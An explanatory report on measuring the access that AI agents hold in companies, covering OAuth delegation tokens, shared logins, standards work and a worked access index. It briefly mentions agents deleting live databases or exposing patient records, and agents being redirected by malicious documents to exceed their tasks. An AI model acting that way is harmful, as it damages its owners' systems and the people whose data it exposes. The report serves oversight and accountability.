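Agents can exploit software flaws as well as credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, argues that the Hugging Face attack relied on "reusable credentials". These were important, but OpenAI's account also describes previously unknown software flaws, which a company with few machine identities could have too. More capable models would be better at finding both credentials and flaws, so p could rise while the number of identities stayed the same. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones,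 to reach similar abilities soon.

So ordinary machine identities do affect the access that an AI could pick up. But the Drift thieves wanted the same kinds of credentials, so the part of R that comes from stored keys largely measures a company's exposure to any intruder. The factors specific to AI are how many agents are running, where they can look and how capable they are, and a count of identities measures none of these.

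### Whether machine identities are the main way in

Some security companies base their arguments on break-ins instead of counts. *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey in which SpyCloud, a security company, questioned 750 security leaders and practitioners in North America and Europe. In the survey, machine identities accounted for 31% of intrusions, compared with 17% for social engineering (tricking people, for example with phishing emails).

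SpyCloud's survey alone doesn't settle whether intruders get in more often through machine identities or phishing. The categories overlap, since an intruder who tricks an employee into handing over an API key could fit both. Respondents may also not know how intruders got in, because only 36% of organisations monitored their machine identities, although 95% thought they had adequate visibility of them. In October 2025, an Infosecurity Magazine headline attributed the opposite finding, that phishing dominates intrusions across the EU, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two results cover different places and periods, so both could be right.

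Even an accurate share of intrusions would not measure AI access. SpyCloud's category combines AI agents with service accounts, API keys and tokens, and Muncaster gives no separate figure for agents. The share can also rise because other attacks fail. Suppose 100 intrusions include 20 through machine identities and 40 through phishing. If better email filters stop 30 of the phishing attacks, the share through machine identities rises from 20% to 29% (20 of 70), although the number is unchanged. Trevor Hilligoss, SpyCloud's chief intelligence officer, similarly says that effective controls push attackers towards whatever the controls don't cover.

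One theft can also count hundreds of times toward the share. If each of Drift's customers reported an intrusion through a machine identity, the share would rise sharply, even though no AI had chosen what to steal. On the other hand, Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases or exposed patient records by mistake. If an agent does this with access its owner gave it, the mistake isn't an intrusion, so a survey of intrusions would leave it out, however much access the agent had.

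## Marking AI agents in identity records, and a better measure

Most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka. A company could work out how much access it has delegated to AI if its records held four facts about each identity: whether an AI runs it, which person or organisation the AI acts for, its effective access, and when that access applies. With some effort, companies can already work out effective access and when it applies from permissions and expiry dates, but their records often don't show whether an AI runs the identity or whom the AI acts for.

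Marking AI agents in identity records would distinguish them from other software, such as a nightly backup program. Recording the name of the person who gives an agent a task also matters because many agents work with that person's permissions, so an agent's own record may list almost none.

Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to manage agents with different degrees of autonomy, from those that need a person's approval to those that act alone. If identity records included each agent's degree of autonomy, they would help a company estimate c, the extent to which an AI directs an identity. Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity details should stay fixed or change with the task. If an identity exists only while the agent is working, a scan on a Sunday might find no agents at a company that runs hundreds on weekdays.

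### How one token can name the user and the agent

OAuth, the standard the print shop used to access a photo album, has an extension that lets a token name two parties. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Suppose Priya, who works in finance at the invented firm, asks an agent to check the expense claims for March.

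1. Priya signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends two tokens to the firm's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. Priya's is the "subject token" and the agent's own is the "actor token". The agent also states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks both tokens. Priya's may include a field called "may_act", which names a party that may act for her.
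4. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token that names both Priya and the agent.
5. The agent presents the new token to the expense system, which decides whether to allow the request and can log both names.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The person the agent acts for | Priya |
| act | The party that is acting | Expenses agent |
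| aud | The service that may accept the token | Expense system |
| scope | What the token allows | Read claims |
| exp | When the token expires | One hour after issue |

This token supplies the person's name, an end time and part of the information about access. It doesn't show that the agent is an AI, because the "act" field can name any kind of actor. In the standard's examples, one actor is an administrator and another is a web service. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors.

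The standard also does not require the server to issue a token that names both parties. If the agent sends only Priya's token, the new token can identify only Priya. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because any service that receives the token treats the agent as Priya. Cancelling her original token does not automatically cancel the new one, so the agent may keep its access until the new token expires.

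Chains of agents are harder to record. If the expenses agent asks a second agent to fetch receipts, the next token can list the second agent as the current actor and, within that entry, the expenses agent as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only", so services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. Suppose the firm has barred the expenses agent from the payroll system but allows Priya and the second agent in. The payroll system cannot then refuse the request on the grounds that the expenses agent started it.

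According to another IETF draft, the standard does not define how to preserve and check the whole chain over several exchanges. Otsuka and colleagues add that each step should narrow the permitted actions, but that services have no shared vocabulary for checking this. One service's "edit claims" permission may allow more or less than another's "finance access", and a program cannot determine which from the names.

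### What a shared login hides

If Priya gives the agent her password instead, the agent has a borrowed identity. It has all her access, and only her name appears in the logs. To stop the agent, the firm has to change her password or suspend her account, which also interrupts her work.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST, describes this sharing of credentials as common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. If a payment goes to the wrong supplier, Priya can say that the agent sent it, and the firm may have no record that proves otherwise. NIST adds that agents running on employees' own computers are hard to list in a central registry.

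The main problem for measurement is that the agent's hours of work are counted as Priya's. A delegated token would let the firm add up the time agents had access on her behalf. Because Priya and the agent share a password, the firm has to estimate that time from other evidence, such as the coding tool's logs.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October it followed its August post with a second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

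The project was still collecting comments in November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre that runs it. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The centre had published a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but not yet the main product that the concept paper promised, a practical guide based on a working example. The initial project also excludes agents from untrusted sources outside the company.

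NIST separately asked for comments on how to secure AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), is the most advanced of the IETF drafts on agents. Employees of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta helped write it. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and doesn't define new protocols. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed an earlier version in April, it was a proposal from individuals, and its security section still read "TODO Security". By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft for further development, but it is not yet a finished standard.

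Other drafts deal with parts of the problem. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to audit agents, because existing audit records do not consistently show who delegated what to whom. IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that a service can check, among other things, for evidence that the user consented.

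Microsoft's Entra already issues identities to agents, even though these standards are still drafts, and Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) mentions a similar release from Okta. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block already uses OAuth together with workload identity standards in its live systems. But they find that vendors' products use incompatible credential formats and represent delegation differently. A company that adds up the agents listed in several products could therefore count the same agent twice.

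### What better records would still leave out

Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent with a valid credential can still exceed its task if a malicious document changes its instructions. A measure of access therefore has to count what an agent could do, not just what its owner intended.

Effective access is also hard to determine from a token. Otsuka and colleagues warn that once an agent has signed in to a Model Context Protocol server, it can use every tool on that server. If the server offers a calendar and a payment system, an agent that needs only the calendar can also make payments.

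Two permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent can leak a customer list only if it can both read the list and send data outside the company. Adding up separate weights for the two permissions would therefore understate the agent's access. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that existing access systems were not built to evaluate such combinations while an agent is working.

### An index for the invented firm

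With these records, the invented firm could calculate a yearly index of AI access based on the earlier formula:

I = (Σ rᵢ·hᵢ + Σ rⱼ·uⱼ) / 8,760

The first sum covers the machine identities marked as run by AI. For each one, r is its reach, on a scale where an ordinary employee's login is 1, and h is the hours in the year when its access was in force. The second sum covers people's logins, and u is the number of hours an agent used each one. A year has 8,760 hours, so an index of 200 means that AI had, on average, as much access as 200 ordinary logins available day and night.

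The firm needs two rules to keep short-lived identities from distorting the index. Hours should include all the time when an agent can get access without a person's approval, even if each token lasts only 15 minutes. Otherwise, adopting what Kurtz and Krawiecka call zero standing privilege, in which agents hold no access between tasks, would lower the index even if an automatic system granted every request. The firm should also count identical copies of an agent with the same permissions as one entry. Without this rule, running 1,000 copies for a day would raise the index even if they could reach no more than one copy could.

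Year 1 is the firm's original position, with agents running 200 of its 50,000 machine identities and none using the logins of its 1,000 staff. Four things change at the start of Year 2:

- The firm deletes 10,000 unused accounts and expired certificates.
- It replaces the agents' one broad account with 40 narrow ones, each valid for 2,000 hours a year.
- It lets agents use two existing administrator accounts that only scripts had used before.
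- 400 employees start letting agents use their logins for 20 hours a week, 45 weeks a year.

The 20 hours match the average time Anthropic reports for Claude Code users. The table shows the weight multiplied by the hours for each group.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 199 agent accounts with a total weight of 170 | 1,489,200 | 1,489,200 |
| One broad agent account with a weight of 30 | 262,800 | 0 |
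| 40 narrow accounts with a weight of 0.1 each | 0 | 8,000 |
| Two administrator accounts with a weight of 30 each | 0 | 525,600 |
| 400 employees' logins with a weight of 1 each | 0 | 360,000 |
| Total | 1,752,000 | 2,382,800 |
| **Index of AI access** | **200** | **272** |
| **Machine identities** | **50,000** | **40,039** |

The number of machine identities falls by 20% and the machine-to-human ratio falls from 50 to 40, but AI access rises by 36%. The clean-up was sensible because an intruder might have used some of the old accounts, but no agent was using them.

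A count of only the identities marked as AI would rise from 200 to 241. That is the right direction, but 39 of the 41 extra identities come from splitting the broad account, a change that reduced AI access. The employees' logins, which add 41 to the index, do not affect this count.

### Objections to the index

The weights are judgements, and nobody can prove that an administrator account is worth 30 ordinary logins rather than 10. If the two administrator accounts in Year 2 weighed 10 each, the index would still rise, to 232. If each employee's login also weighed only 0.1, because the agents could open just one or two applications through it, the index would fall to 195. The firm should publish its weights, use the same ones every year, and show whether the index still moves in the same direction under other reasonable weights. If it doesn't, the firm cannot tell from the index whether AI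 access has grown. Comparisons between companies would also need a common set of weights.

The index treats an agent that needs approval for every action the same as one that works alone. The firm could multiply each entry by a factor c, set lower for agents that need approval, but this would add another judgement. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, so a firm that lowers c for each approval step may understate the access its agents have in practice. Leaving c at 1 for marked identities is simpler and more cautious.

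The index also misses agents outside the firm's systems. An outside company's AI product may hold an OAuth token for the firm's customer records, as Drift did. The firm can see which tokens it has approved, so it can add these grants to the index, though it may need to ask the other company whether an AI uses them. Customers' own agents are harder to include because, as NIST notes, a company may not be able to tell an agent from a customer if the customer has shared a password. Like the earlier formula, the index leaves out access that an agent could reach but does not hold.

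Firms may also mislabel identities, by accident or to look safer. Some labels depend entirely on the owner's honesty. An agent that uses Google's protocol for communication between agents publishes an "agent card" describing its skills, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party checks it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to evidence such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking that evidence before every critical operation. This would make it harder to pass off one program as another, but it wouldn't expose an agent that nobody had registered.

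An auditor could look for unregistered agents by taking a random sample. Suppose the auditor investigates 500 of the 49,800 unmarked identities in Year 1 and finds that AI agents use 5 of them. That suggests the whole firm has about 500 unmarked agent identities, more than twice the number it had marked. Because of sampling error, the true number could be between about 160 and 1,150, but even 160 would mean the firm's records were badly incomplete. The auditor should also check every very powerful account, since a random sample would probably miss most of them.

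Finally, better marking could look like growth in AI use. Suppose agents used 350 identities in both years, but the firm marked only 200 of them in Year 1 and found the rest in Year 2. The number of marked identities would rise by 75% although the number agents used had not changed. To avoid this, the record should include both the date an AI first used the identity and the date someone marked it. The firm could then revise the Year 1 figure to 350. The date of first use also matters when a platform issues new identities to agents that have been working for months.

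### The best cheap measure available now

Few companies have the records to calculate the full index. A measure that needs fewer records is the number of identities that are marked as AI agents and have administrator rights. At the invented firm, this number rises from 1 to 2 while the count of all machine identities falls.

This measure needs no weights and focuses on the few accounts that tend to hold most of the permissions. A company whose records don't mark agents can still produce it by asking the owners of its most powerful machine identities whether an AI can use those identities.

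The company should also ask its human administrators whether they let agents use their logins. If five of the 400 employees in Year 2 were administrators, AI would have administrator rights through seven identities instead of two. A count of machine identities alone would miss those five.

The measure leaves out the combined access of many ordinary accounts, and a company could improve its result by removing the administrator title from an account that keeps nearly the same powers. The definition should therefore depend on effective access. For example, it could include any identity that can change other accounts' permissions or delete an important database, directly or through another account. It should exclude accounts that control only a test system. Otherwise, a company that gives each agent its own isolated test system would appear to have given agents control of its most important systems.
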